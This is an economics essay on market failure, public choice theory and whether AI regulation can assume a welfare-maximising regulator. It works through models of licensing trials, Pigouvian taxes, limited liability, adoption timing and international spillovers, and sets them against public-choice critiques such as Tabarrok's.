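# Can Government Be Treated as a Welfare Maximiser? Market Failure, Public Choice and AI Regulation

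## Market failure, welfare and the regulator economists assume

A market failure occurs when free exchange fails to bring about a change that would benefit some people and harm nobody. The term comes from welfare economics, which judges how well an economy serves the people in it. Economists have long used the idea to explain why governments regulate industries, and many people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence reason the same way. They argue that AI companies do not bear the full cost of the harm their systems might do to outsiders, so an unregulated market will produce too much risk and government should regulate it.

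Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* gives the general version of this argument. Markets fail in a few well-known ways, these failures lower welfare, and correcting them takes outside intervention, "most often taking the form of government regulation". It adds that regulators are imperfect too and can make a market less efficient.

The step from "the market fails" to "government should regulate" requires a premise about government. Market failure is a reason to give power to a legislature or an agency only if that body would make the improvement that the market fails to make, or would at least leave people better off than the market does.

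### What it means for a market to fail

The definition relies on Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Suppose a laboratory owns idle computer chips, and a hospital would pay more for them than the laboratory thinks they are worth. This is inefficient because a sale would help both. An efficient outcome can still be terrible. If one person owned everything, helping anyone else might require taking something from the owner, in which case the outcome would be efficient.

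The case for expecting markets to be efficient rests on the first welfare theorem. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, Arrow (1969) calls the theorem's main condition the "universality of markets". Everything that affects people's well-being must be something they buy at a price, and what a firm can produce must not depend on what other people do. If this condition holds, everyone faces the same prices, and nobody is large enough to move them, the outcome of competitive trade is Pareto efficient.

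The proof starts by supposing that a different outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the goods this person would receive must cost more than he could afford, or he would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones. In total, the goods in the supposed outcome are therefore worth more at market prices than everything the economy has and makes. But firms have already chosen the most valuable production they can at those prices, so the supposed outcome is impossible.

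The argument fails wherever something people care about has no price. Economists usually sort these failures, along with cases where a seller can influence prices, into four kinds.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. The idea goes back to *The Economics of Welfare*, in which the Cambridge economist Pigou observed that industrialists care about the private product of their operations and not the social one. The usual example is a factory that dumps waste in a river and ruins a fishery downstream. An example in AI is a company that collects subscription fees for a model that can help criminals break into computers, while strangers bear the losses from the break-ins.

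A good is public if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can stop people who have not paid from using it. A published method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models helps every developer, so each has a reason to let another fund the research.

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not. For example, a company that trains a diagnostic system can judge its error rate better than the hospital that buys it.

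Market power is the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing customers to a rival. If only two or three companies can afford to train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), their customers may have no alternative supplier.

The list varies a little from author to author (Brookings includes the overuse of shared resources, such as fishing grounds, where others include public goods). A bigger difficulty is how common these failures are. Arrow thought that most important transactions about the future have no market. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reviews Stiglitz's theorem with Bruce Greenwald, by which economies with imperfect information and missing markets are inefficient even in a "constrained" sense, compared with what a planner could do under similar limits. This makes the first half of the argument for regulating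 AI easy to establish but less informative, because if nearly every market fails by this standard, a legislature cannot use failure alone to decide which ones to regulate.

### Ranking the outcomes

Pareto efficiency gives little guidance on who should get what. To choose between two efficient outcomes, an economist needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that turns the well-being or preferences of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. The American economist Abram Bergson set out the idea in 1938. In its common form, the function takes everyone's level of well-being, u₁ to uₙ, and returns a single number, W(u₁, …, uₙ).

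Suppose a government has three possible AI policies, and only two groups matter, software users and office clerks. Policy A would leave them with well-being of 10 and 2 respectively, policy B with 6 and 5, and policy C with 5 and 4. Both groups prefer B to C, so the Pareto test rules out C, but it can't rank A against B. A welfare function that adds up well-being ranks A first, by 12 to 11, while one that counts only the worse-off group ranks B first, by 5 to 2.

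A welfare maximiser is an agent that always picks the option ranked highest by a social welfare function. The instruction to maximise welfare is incomplete until someone specifies that function, and Arrow's theorem casts doubt on whether a democracy could derive one from its citizens' preferences. In many economic models, the modeller skips this question by choosing a function, then adds the limits that resources and technology impose and solves for the best outcome. Economists call this the planner's problem.

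In *Make Economics Policy-Relevant*, Holcombe (2019) traces the habit of treating government as a welfare maximiser through a century of economics. Frank Ramsey did this in 1928 to work out how much a nation should save. In 1944 Abba Lerner derived the conditions for an optimal allocation of resources and then advised governments to bring them about. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public goods is titled "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", but Holcombe points out that Samuelson did not explain how a government would succeed where the market had not. Holcombe calls the government assumed in this work the "omniscient benevolent dictator".

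### Four assumptions about the regulator

The ideal regulator in these models wants to maximise welfare, knows enough to do so, acts as one agent and can enforce its decisions. Each of these four assumptions can fail separately, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the others.

Motive is the assumption that the regulator wants to maximise welfare. Holcombe follows James Buchanan, a founder of public choice (the study of politics with the tools of economics), in asking why economists who expect people in business to be self-interested should expect anything different from people in office. Elected officials, for instance, have reason to give extra weight to what happens before the next election. Brookings raises a similar worry about AI, that large companies could use the arguments of sincere safety campaigners to win rules that keep out new competitors, and that politicians who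 want the companies' support could go along.

A regulator also needs to know how large the harm is. A Pigouvian tax, for example, is set equal to the external harm that an activity causes, so that the actor takes the harm into account. Holcombe, citing William Baumol, notes that the tax must match the harm exactly and change with it, yet nobody can observe the harm directly. He concludes that a government without omniscience cannot remove the market failure, and that even an improvement is "only a conjecture".

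The second conclusion seems too strong. In the simplest model, with straight-line supply and demand and a constant harm of h per unit, a tax of t per unit leaves a welfare loss proportional to (h − t)², compared with h² without a tax. Any tax between zero and 2h is therefore better than none, ignoring the cost of administering it. If the true harm is 20, a tax of 30 still does some good, but a tax of 50 makes matters worse. A regulator therefore needs to know the harm exactly only to set the best tax, and can improve on no tax with a much rougher estimate. Regulators may well be able to estimate the harm from river pollution to within a factor of two, but informed estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened can easily differ by much more than that.

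Unity means that the regulator acts as one agent with one plan. Real governments consist of legislatures, agencies, courts and often states or provinces. Even if all of them are public-spirited and well informed, together they can produce a policy that none of them would have chosen. For example, a legislature might pass a strict AI law, an agency might exempt half the industry, and a court might strike down part of what remains. Holcombe extends the point to actual dictators, who have to keep their supporters content to stay in power.

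The remaining assumption is that the government can enforce its decisions. The word "dictator" implies both unity and this power, but firms may still ignore a united government. An AI regulator would have to notice that a company was training a dangerous model, impose a penalty large enough to matter, and enforce its rules against developers who could do the same work in another country.

Economists can relax these assumptions one at a time. The planner in the Greenwald–Stiglitz result has limited information, so the case for intervention does not require omniscience, though it still requires a planner who wants the improvement and can carry it out.

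### From Pigou to "government failure"

Pigou was much less confident about using taxes and rules to correct markets than economists' current use of his name suggests. Where self-interest misdirects resources, he wrote, there is a "prima facie case" for public intervention, but it remains only prima facie until someone has examined the government agencies that would intervene. He warned that one cannot expect a public authority to "attain, or [...] even whole-heartedly seek, that ideal" which economists imagine in their studies. He had published nearly the same warning in 1912, as a writer for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) points out.

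Pigou listed four defects of elected assemblies as managers of industry, and they match the four assumptions fairly well. Voters choose members for reasons that have little to do with their competence to run an industry. Membership keeps changing, so policy also keeps changing. A town's boundaries may be far too small for an electricity network. Organised voters can press for what suits them. His remedy was the specialist commission, whose members serve long terms and are partly protected from electoral pressure. He thought such commissions had made intervention worthwhile in some cases where it previously would not have been. His optimism about them is open to doubt, but he saw that the argument needed a premise about government and tried to supply one.

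Much of that caution disappeared after the Second World War. *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (Bator, 1958) gave economists both the term and a classification. Francis Bator sorted failures into ownership externalities, where people cannot charge for a benefit they provide; technical externalities, where large-scale production is so much cheaper that competition breaks down; and public good externalities. Information asymmetry became prominent later, with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the market for bad used cars. Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, stress how abstract Bator's exercise was. He measured a market's performance against the solution to a welfare-maximising problem, so his "failure" described a gap between two models. According to Marciano and Medema, most economists of the period could think of no remedy other than state action guided by experts.

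The reaction came mainly from economists at Chicago and Virginia. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved could sometimes resolve an externality by bargaining, and that where bargaining was too costly, economists should compare the available institutions with each other and with leaving the problem alone. Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock modelled politicians and voters as people with their own aims. In 1964 Coase complained that the literature had a category for market failure but none for government failure, a term economists soon adopted.

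Government failure is government action, or failure to act, that leaves society worse off than an available alternative. Including failure to act is contentious. *What Is Government Failure?*, an essay from the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that many people use the phrase as if only action could fail, which makes less government look better by definition. The essay rightly rejects this usage, because a government that lets a factory poison a river has also decided who bears the harm.

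The older term meanwhile became part of official procedure. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which the same essay quotes, lists "material failures of private markets" among the things that can create a compelling public need for regulation. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe a 1994 federal standard that required trailer homes to withstand stronger winds. The government justified the standard by citing asymmetric information and externalities in the market for manufactured housing.

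### Benchmark or prediction

None of this makes the ideal regulator a useless idea. It depends on what an economist does with it.

Let W* stand for welfare under the best possible policy, M for welfare under the unregulated market, and G for welfare under the rules that an actual government would write and enforce. A market failure means that W* is greater than M, but the case for regulation depends on G being greater than M. Since G can be anywhere at or below W*, demonstrating a market failure is not enough to show that regulation would improve welfare.

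An economist who uses the ideal regulator as a benchmark calculates W* to learn how much is at stake and what a good policy would look like. Using the ideal regulator as a prediction means assuming that G equals W* or comes close. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption explicitly, but economists make it implicitly when they derive the optimal tax and end the paper by recommending that the government adopt it. Milton Friedman criticised Lerner for this in a 1947 review, quoted by Holcombe, in which he wrote that much of what looked like a concrete proposal was "an admonition to the state that it behave correctly and intelligently".

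Critics of government can just as easily make the opposite error. Showing that G falls short of W* shows only that government is imperfect, and M falls short of W* as well. Harold Demsetz called judging a real institution against an ideal one the "nirvana approach", the phrase that gives the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) its title. The term describes both errors. There are also options besides M and G. Arrow noted that collective action against a market failure need not come from government, and suggested that shared norms of behaviour often help to correct such failures.

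On AI, people fill in the missing premise in four main ways. Some treat AI risk as an ordinary, though very large, externality and want government to tax or limit it as it would pollution. Public-choice economists answer that nobody has shown that officials would have enough knowledge or incentive to do better than the market. Others accept that regulators are flawed but still favour regulation, because they expect that companies racing each other would do worse. A fourth group would change who writes the rules and what constrains them before giving anyone more power over AI.

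## The case for AI regulation as a correction of market failure

The simplest case for regulating AI is that its risks are an externality, like river pollution, so companies release powerful models too soon and too widely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and recommend a two-stage procedure. The government first decides whether a new system needs a trial on a limited number of users, and then uses the results to decide whether the developer may sell it to everyone.

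Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax to correct an externality. Guerreiro and colleagues think a tax would do worse, because developers may honestly underrate the danger and a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means.

### A developer and a hundred households

The model has two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. It has N identical households and one developer, who has built an algorithm and decides how many licences to sell in each period. A household that buys a licence gets a benefit of u.

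The algorithm can do two kinds of harm. Internal harm falls on the user, for example when an app manipulates people into choices they regret. External harm, such as fraud or false information, falls on every household, whether or not it bought a licence. The external harm to each household grows in proportion to the number of users, so each additional licence makes everybody slightly worse off.

Nobody knows in advance how severe either harm will be. Each harm is the square of a random variable with mean zero, so a deviation in either direction causes harm, and the expected harm equals the variance, σ². Households anticipate the expected internal harm and will pay at most u − σ²(internal) for a licence. The developer has no competitors and charges exactly that. It also suffers some of the external harm, in a proportion χ, where χ = 0 means none and χ = 1 means as much as one household.

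The developer may be more optimistic than the rest of society. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as honest disagreement and point to the split among AI's pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's threats to humanity, while Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as overblown.

Suppose first that nobody can undo a release. The developer then releases the algorithm if

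u − σ²(internal) ≥ χσ²(external),

where σ²(external) is the developer's own estimate. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being, the developer's included, releases it only if

u − σ²(internal) ≥ (N + χ)σ²(external),

using society's estimate. Apart from any disagreement about σ², the two rules differ only by N, which stands for all the other people who suffer the harm.

Invented numbers illustrate how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose there are 100 households, χ is 1, u − σ²(internal) is 10, and the external variance is 0.5. For each licence sold, the developer gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, while society gets 10 − (101 × 0.5), a loss of 40.5. If the developer sells to all 100 households, it gains 950 and society loses 4,050. The developer would keep releasing until the external harm it expected to bear itself reached 10 per licence, whereas the planner would stop at about 0.1. This gap does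 not depend on the developer being optimistic, since the developer and the planner both expect a harm of 0.5.

The gap widens if households overlook the internal harm because of poor self-control or misinformation, a case Guerreiro and colleagues also consider. Say the benefit of 10 consists of 12 in usefulness minus 2 in internal harm. Households that overlook the harm will pay 12, so the developer's gain rises to 11.5 per licence while society's loss stays at 40.5. These households don't put pressure on the developer, as cautious buyers would, by refusing to pay much for a product that harms them.

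### Taxing the harm

The most direct Pigouvian tax charges the developer afterwards for the harm all the households actually suffered. A court that awarded full damages would have the same effect. In the example, the developer expects a bill of 100 × 0.5 = 50 per licence. Its expected result is then 10 − 0.5 − 50 = −40.5, equal to society's expected loss, so it keeps the algorithm off the market, as the planner would.

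This tax avoids part of the knowledge problem that Holcombe raised about Pigouvian taxes, because the government can measure the harm after it happens instead of predicting it. Measuring the harm and tracing it to the right company may still be hard with AI, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it is unclear how anyone could work out how much of an election result was due to one company's model.

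The tax's second weakness is that the developer acts on what it expects to pay. Suppose society still expects a harm of 0.5 but the developer expects only 0.05. After subtracting an expected tax of 5 per licence and a harm to itself of 0.05, the developer still expects a gain of 4.95, so it goes ahead. If society is right, the tax will average 50 per licence, but the harm will have happened by the time it is charged. The disagreement has to be large, since with these numbers the developer goes ahead only if its estimate is less than about a fifth of society's. Hinton and LeCun, for example, could plausibly differ by that much.

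A government can avoid relying on the developer's expectations by collecting the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this also fails when developers' beliefs are private, though the failure is limited. One problem is that the optimistic developer still underestimates the harm to itself, by 0.45 per licence in the example. To correct for this, the government would have to charge optimists more, so it would need to know what each developer believes. It could not find out by asking, since any developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

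In the example this hardly matters. A tax of 50 set in advance would leave the optimistic developer expecting to lose 40.05 per licence, so it would not release the algorithm. The government could stop any release by taxing away all the revenue. In the second period, the model's best tax policy does this for algorithms that are not worth releasing and sets a tax of zero for those that are. A tax set in advance therefore does as well as a ban when the choice is between selling to everyone and selling to nobody, but it works badly when the choice is how large a trial to run.

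### A trial, then a decision

If the developer can withdraw the algorithm after the first period, a trial may be worthwhile even when a full release looks harmful, because a good result would allow everyone to use the algorithm later. In the model, a larger trial is more likely to produce a clear result, but each additional tester also does external harm, just as other users do.

The example also assumes, again with invented numbers, an 80 per cent chance that the harm is 0.01 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 2.46, which gives the expected harm of 0.5. A trial on 20 households is certain to show which is true. A smaller trial has a chance of success equal to the square root of the share of those 20 households that take part. Both periods count equally.

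Under these assumptions the planner would choose about four testers. They cost society 4 × 40.5 = 162 and give about a 45 per cent chance of a clear result. If the result shows that the harm is mild, releasing the algorithm to everyone is worth 899. The expected benefit of the trial is about 320. A trial on all 20 households would certainly settle the question, but it would cost 810 and have an expected benefit of 719.

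If a developer that shared society's beliefs had to pay a tax equal to the government's estimate of the harm, it would also choose four testers. The optimist who expects a harm of 0.05 is about 98 per cent sure that the harm is mild, so it expects more from the trial and would choose about six. The government could raise the tax until the optimist chose four, but then a developer with society's beliefs would choose too few. No single tax rate would lead both developers to choose the right number, and the government does not know which beliefs a developer holds.

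A limit on the number of testers avoids this. If the government allows at most four testers, every developer in the model tests on exactly four, because each wants to test on at least that many. The government then looks at the result and either permits a general release or orders the developer to withdraw. It never has to find out what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reproduces the planner's choices in both periods.

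The proof assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than society, because a limit can stop a company from selling too much but can't make it sell more. A developer that feared the technology more than the government did, or feared lawsuits, might still shelve an algorithm that was worth testing.

The comparison with taxes also applies only to flat taxes, which charge the same amount for each licence. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that confiscates a developer's revenue unless it sells exactly the number of licences the planner wants. This tax works as well as the limit and is in effect the same policy. The relevant comparison is therefore between fixing the quantity and letting the developer choose it at a price. In the illustration, the flat tax results in two testers too many. The theorem proves that testing with approval is better than a flat tax, but the size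 of the advantage depends on numbers that nobody has for AI.

Governments already use similar procedures elsewhere. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms test financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Companies sometimes restrict themselves voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. In their economic model, an unregulated developer restricts access when the harm it expects to suffer itself exceeds what it could charge, though it then tests on more people than the planner would.

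### When the developer cannot pay

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by assuming that the taxes a developer pays in any period cannot exceed its sales revenue.

If the harm in the example is mild, the tax on realised harm is 1 per licence. If it is severe, the tax should be 246, but the developer has only the 10 it charged. The developer therefore expects to pay (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8 per licence, where without the cap it would expect to pay 50. After subtracting the harm to itself, it expects to gain 6.7, so it releases the algorithm even though it agrees with society about every probability. Making the severe harm ten times worse would not increase what the developer pays.

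For catastrophic risks, the argument from limited liability seems stronger than the one from optimism. A critic can reply to the optimism argument that the developer may be right and the government wrong. But limited liability gives even a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs a reason to take risks that society should refuse.

Collecting the tax in advance helps with the release decision, because taking the whole 10 leaves the developer with no profit, but it makes the trial worse. The tax can take no more than the testers pay, so the developer's only loss from a trial is the 0.5 per tester that it suffers itself. It would therefore test on 20 households, while the planner would test on four. A limit on the number of testers still works. Guerreiro and colleagues also mention compulsory insurance, but they note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

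Economists who worry about AI's externalities disagree about liability. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, read the theoretical literature as much more favourable to liability than to bans when a technology is changing quickly. They argue that a regulator who bans one line of research cannot know what benefits it would have brought, or what the researchers will work on next. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only where the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

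Guerreiro and colleagues accept part of this. They expect liability to work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They suggest that the United States' reliance on liability fits a belief that developers know best, while Europe's rules suit deep disagreement. In their model, however, the developer knows no more than society. The two start with different opinions, and only a trial of the AI system can give either of them more information. If developers are optimistic because they have studied their systems more closely, the government should take their optimism seriously and has a weaker case for overruling them.

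Bryan and Teodoridis also discuss a positive externality. An inventor does not collect the benefits that later inventors get from building on the work, so an unregulated market may do too little research. The developer in the model captures the algorithm's full benefit, because it charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them and nobody else benefits. If each licence in the example also gave outsiders knowledge worth more than 40.5, releasing the algorithm would be right after all. A regulator who corrects the harm but ignores the spillover can therefore make matters worse, which is one reason Bryan and Teodoridis want regulators to specify exactly which market failure they are correcting.

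### Where the ideal regulator comes in

Guerreiro and colleagues first calculate what a welfare-maximising planner would do, and then show how a regulator with the same aims and estimates can achieve that outcome. Three of the four assumptions about the ideal regulator hold in full. The regulator wants to maximise total well-being (an official with other aims would set different limits), no other agency or court obstructs it, and the developer obeys.

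The assumption about knowledge holds only in part, since the regulator does not know the actual harm or what the developer believes. But it must know how much users value the algorithm, how likely each possible harm is, and how reliable a trial of a given size would be. After the trial, it sees the same result as the developer, who cannot hide or distort it.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the planner's own beliefs, a less obvious assumption that follows earlier work in economics. If the optimistic developer in the irreversible case was right and the harm was 0.05 all along, society would have gained 4.95 from each licence, or 495 in total, and a ban would have prevented this. The ban would still be optimal in the model, because the planner expected a harm of 0.5.

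This is defensible, since the regulator has to use some estimate and nobody knows the truth yet (whose estimate it should use when citizens disagree is a further question). But relying on an estimate limits what the theorem can establish. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that testing with approval reliably carries out the regulator's judgement, but not that the judgement is good, or better than the developer's.

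Bryan and Teodoridis cite the European Commission's early 2021 proposal for an AI Act as a reason for doubt. The proposal was more than 100 pages long but did not contain the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". It listed education and law enforcement among high-risk uses but placed no restrictions on AI agents that act independently. Three years later, the systems missing from the proposal had become regulators' main concern. A trial partly solves this problem because the regulator can learn from results instead of relying on a forecast. But the regulator still has to decide which systems need a trial and what to look for, and the 2021 proposal suggests that officials can miss the most important ones.

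Guerreiro and colleagues mention regulatory capture, the bending of rules towards the interests of an organised group, only in their conclusion. They call it a significant risk and cite the standard economic work on it, but they do not model it. This omission weakens the case for their preferred policy, testing with approval, more than it would weaken the case for a tax on realised harm. Testing with approval performs best with an ideal regulator, but it also gives a bad regulator the most power, because the government decides whether a product can be released at all. Under the tax, the developer makes that decision and the government charges for any harm that results.

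### Waiting, or deploying to find out

The trial in this model is a compromise between caution and learning. Other economists have studied each separately and reach opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for delaying adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes one less likely. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend adoption to the others as confidence grows.

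Their numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. It also assumes that half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The chance of a disaster then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

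There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and with rapid growth, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little compared with an irreversible disaster. This result depends on the damage being large. Where the damage in a sector would be smaller than the sector's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

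Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use of AI that is terrible for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. A tax tailored to each sector corrects both problems. A single tax for all sectors cannot change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. (They call this a regulatory sandbox as well, but it restricts whole sectors and does not involve a trial on a few users.)

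This planner needs some knowledge of the damage sector by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman think that is reasonable, since the EU's AI Act already sorts uses of AI by risk, but their own formula suggests that rough knowledge may not be enough. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times output, and firms would bear half of that damage, the figures from their example give a starting tax of 71 per cent of the sector's output if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 per cent if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Both growth rates fall within one published range of forecasts, so a regulator who chose the wrong one would set the tax at about seven times the right level, or a seventh of it.

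The planner must also stick to the policy for decades. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner doesn't face elections, but a real government would have to keep a profitable technology out of part of the economy through many of them, and for longer than most officials' careers. The case for relaxing the rules would grow stronger every year that nothing went wrong.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society can learn about AI's dangers just by waiting. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by deployment, in which harms become apparent only when people use the technology. If society can find out whether AI is harmful only by deploying it, a pause provides no information about harm.

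Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner with no prospect of learning should deploy AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. Now let a full deployment in the first period reveal the truth, and let the planner withdraw AI if the news is bad. Deployment is then worthwhile up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. At 35 per cent, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but has a 65 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining from it later, which is worth 0.585. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the formula for this cut-off that would raise it to 61 per cent, but the payoffs given in its proof lead to 39.)

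If nobody can reverse a deployment, the advice depends on how optimistic the planner was at the start. An optimistic planner, who would otherwise have deployed AI everywhere, should hold some of it back. A planner who is pessimistic, but not too pessimistic, may want to deploy a little, because even a small deployment that nobody can undo might teach society something useful about whether to expand it. Guerreiro and colleagues miss this possibility because they model the irreversible case by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to learn.

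Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about facts, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. Gans accepts that laboratories can screen products whose effects are the same outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials. He doubts that they can predict how people will change their behaviour, such as how students will respond over several years to a tool that writes essays. A dangerous capability that a developer can measure before release, such as hacking, seems more like the drug case.

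Gans describes his paper as normative. It asks what a planner ought to do and leaves aside whether there is a case for intervening at all. His planner has to notice harm promptly and then withdraw a technology that people have started to rely on. A real government that was slow to do either would lose much of the benefit of deploying early. Gans also notes that his single planner doesn't exist, since policymakers act at best for one country, and each may prefer to let other countries run the experiment.

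### More than one government

The externality argument has a serious gap because much of the harm from AI can cross borders and there is no world planner to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several difficulties that arise without strong international coordination, including harm in countries other than the one that built the system and companies relocating to avoid strict rules. Guerreiro and colleagues limit their analysis to one country and say that cooperation is essential when the harms cross borders.

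*Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (Lian and Schaab, 2026) treats governments as strategic actors, so what each has reason to do about AI depends on what the others do. It drops the assumption that regulation comes from one agent with one plan, but leaves open whether each government serves its own citizens well.

Suppose, in a variation on the earlier example, that the developer and ten of the 100 households live in one country and the other 90 live abroad. The home government is honest and well informed, but it maximises only the welfare of its own residents. Each licence earns the developer 10 and does harm of 0.5 to the developer and to each of the 100 households. The home country gains 10 − (11 × 0.5) = 4.5 per licence, so its government approves the release, although the world as a whole still loses 40.5 per licence, as before.

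Better officials in that country would not change the decision, since its government already does what its citizens would want. An agreement could still make everyone better off. A full release gains the home country 450 but loses households abroad 4,500, so any payment from them between those amounts in return for preventing it would benefit both sides. Someone would have to negotiate the payment and then check that the developer had not released the algorithm anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such negotiations can take a long time between countries with different priorities, and that coordination leaves countries less room to experiment with their own rules.

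## The public-choice case against assuming an ideal regulator

The home government in the last example did what its citizens would have wanted. Public-choice economists doubt that real governments usually do even that, and the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok applies their doubts to AI in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He accepts that AI has large externalities and that competition may push companies to develop it too fast, but he still expects more government control to increase the worst dangers and give up much of the benefit.

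Tabarrok had made the general point earlier in 2024, after President Javier Milei of Argentina told a conference of American conservatives not to endorse the idea of market failure. Tabarrok wrote that markets do fail, but that economists go wrong when they infer that governments will reliably improve on them. His example was coal in West Virginia. Coal smoke is one of the best-understood externalities in economics, and a textbook regulator would tax the plants for it. The state government has instead used its power to subsidise and protect them, which makes the externality larger.

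### Tabarrok's premises

Tabarrok starts from the claim that governments are not welfare maximisers. He sees a government's actions as the combined result of thousands of people who pursue their own welfare and whose aims are only loosely aligned. If he is right, the assumptions of motive and unity both fail. But this doesn't show whether such a government would regulate AI too much, too little or in the wrong places, so he adds claims about officials' incentives.

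Officials have reason to please voters in their own country before the next election. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other countries and later years, so Tabarrok expects governments to ignore it, as he thinks they have ignored public debt and climate change. His argument depends on how soon a catastrophe might come. A politician can safely ignore a disaster that is 40 years away, but not one that might happen during her own term, because it could end her career and her own voters would be among the victims.

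Tabarrok treats misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm, like the risks of any other technology. He predicts some reasonable rules and many costly ones that protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. His evidence is a 2023 Senate hearing at which one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third, Richard Blumenthal, quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. The hearing is good evidence of what senators cared about in 2023, but weaker evidence of what laws Congress would pass.

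Misalignment is the danger that AI systems will act on their own against human interests. Tabarrok wrote that no government would consider rules against it. That claim described politics in April 2024, and it has become outdated faster than the rest of his argument.

He also argues that governments have strong reasons to push AI forward themselves, for weapons, policing and propaganda. He points out that they cracked down on civilian uses of nuclear technology while racing each other to build bombs. Regulation of private AI might likewise slow useful applications and leave the most dangerous ones alone.

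Tabarrok thinks that persuading governments to act against these incentives could backfire. The most campaigners can expect, in his view, is what the American environmental movement achieved in the 1970s. It won sweeping laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. Tabarrok argues that the act now delays solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects get exemptions. The example is a problem for his other premises, though, because it shows that officials' incentives can't fully explain which laws pass. By his own account, these laws did not clearly serve any existing government incentive, and they restricted the federal government more than anyone else.

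Tabarrok needs only the premise that governments do not maximise welfare to conclude that an externality alone does not justify regulation. His title suggests a stronger claim, that regulation would make AI more dangerous. To show that, he also has to be right about officials' incentives and compare them with companies' incentives.

Tabarrok took up that comparison in the discussion below the post. He conceded that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", but argued that firms take better account of the future. A farmer who is about to retire will not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician who is about to leave office has nothing to sell. The example works because the farmer owns the soil. Poisoning a stranger's well would lower the farm's price only if the stranger could make the farm's owner pay. Likewise, an AI company's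 value reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. Tabarrok's critics mostly respond by asking what would happen with no regulation at all.

### The same people in different jobs

Tabarrok's view of officials comes from James Buchanan and his colleagues. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003) presents public choice as a correction to economists who judged real markets against "an idealised politics". He denies that public choice is an ideology hostile to government.

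Economists call the underlying principle behavioural symmetry. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan defend it in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. Suppose an economist models company directors as selfish and regulators as public-spirited, and finds that regulation raises welfare. The economist cannot tell whether the result comes from the institutions' rules or only from the different motives assumed for the people in them. Brennan and Buchanan therefore insist on assuming the same motives in both institutions. Officials may still behave differently from directors, but the economist has to derive the difference from the rules each group faces.

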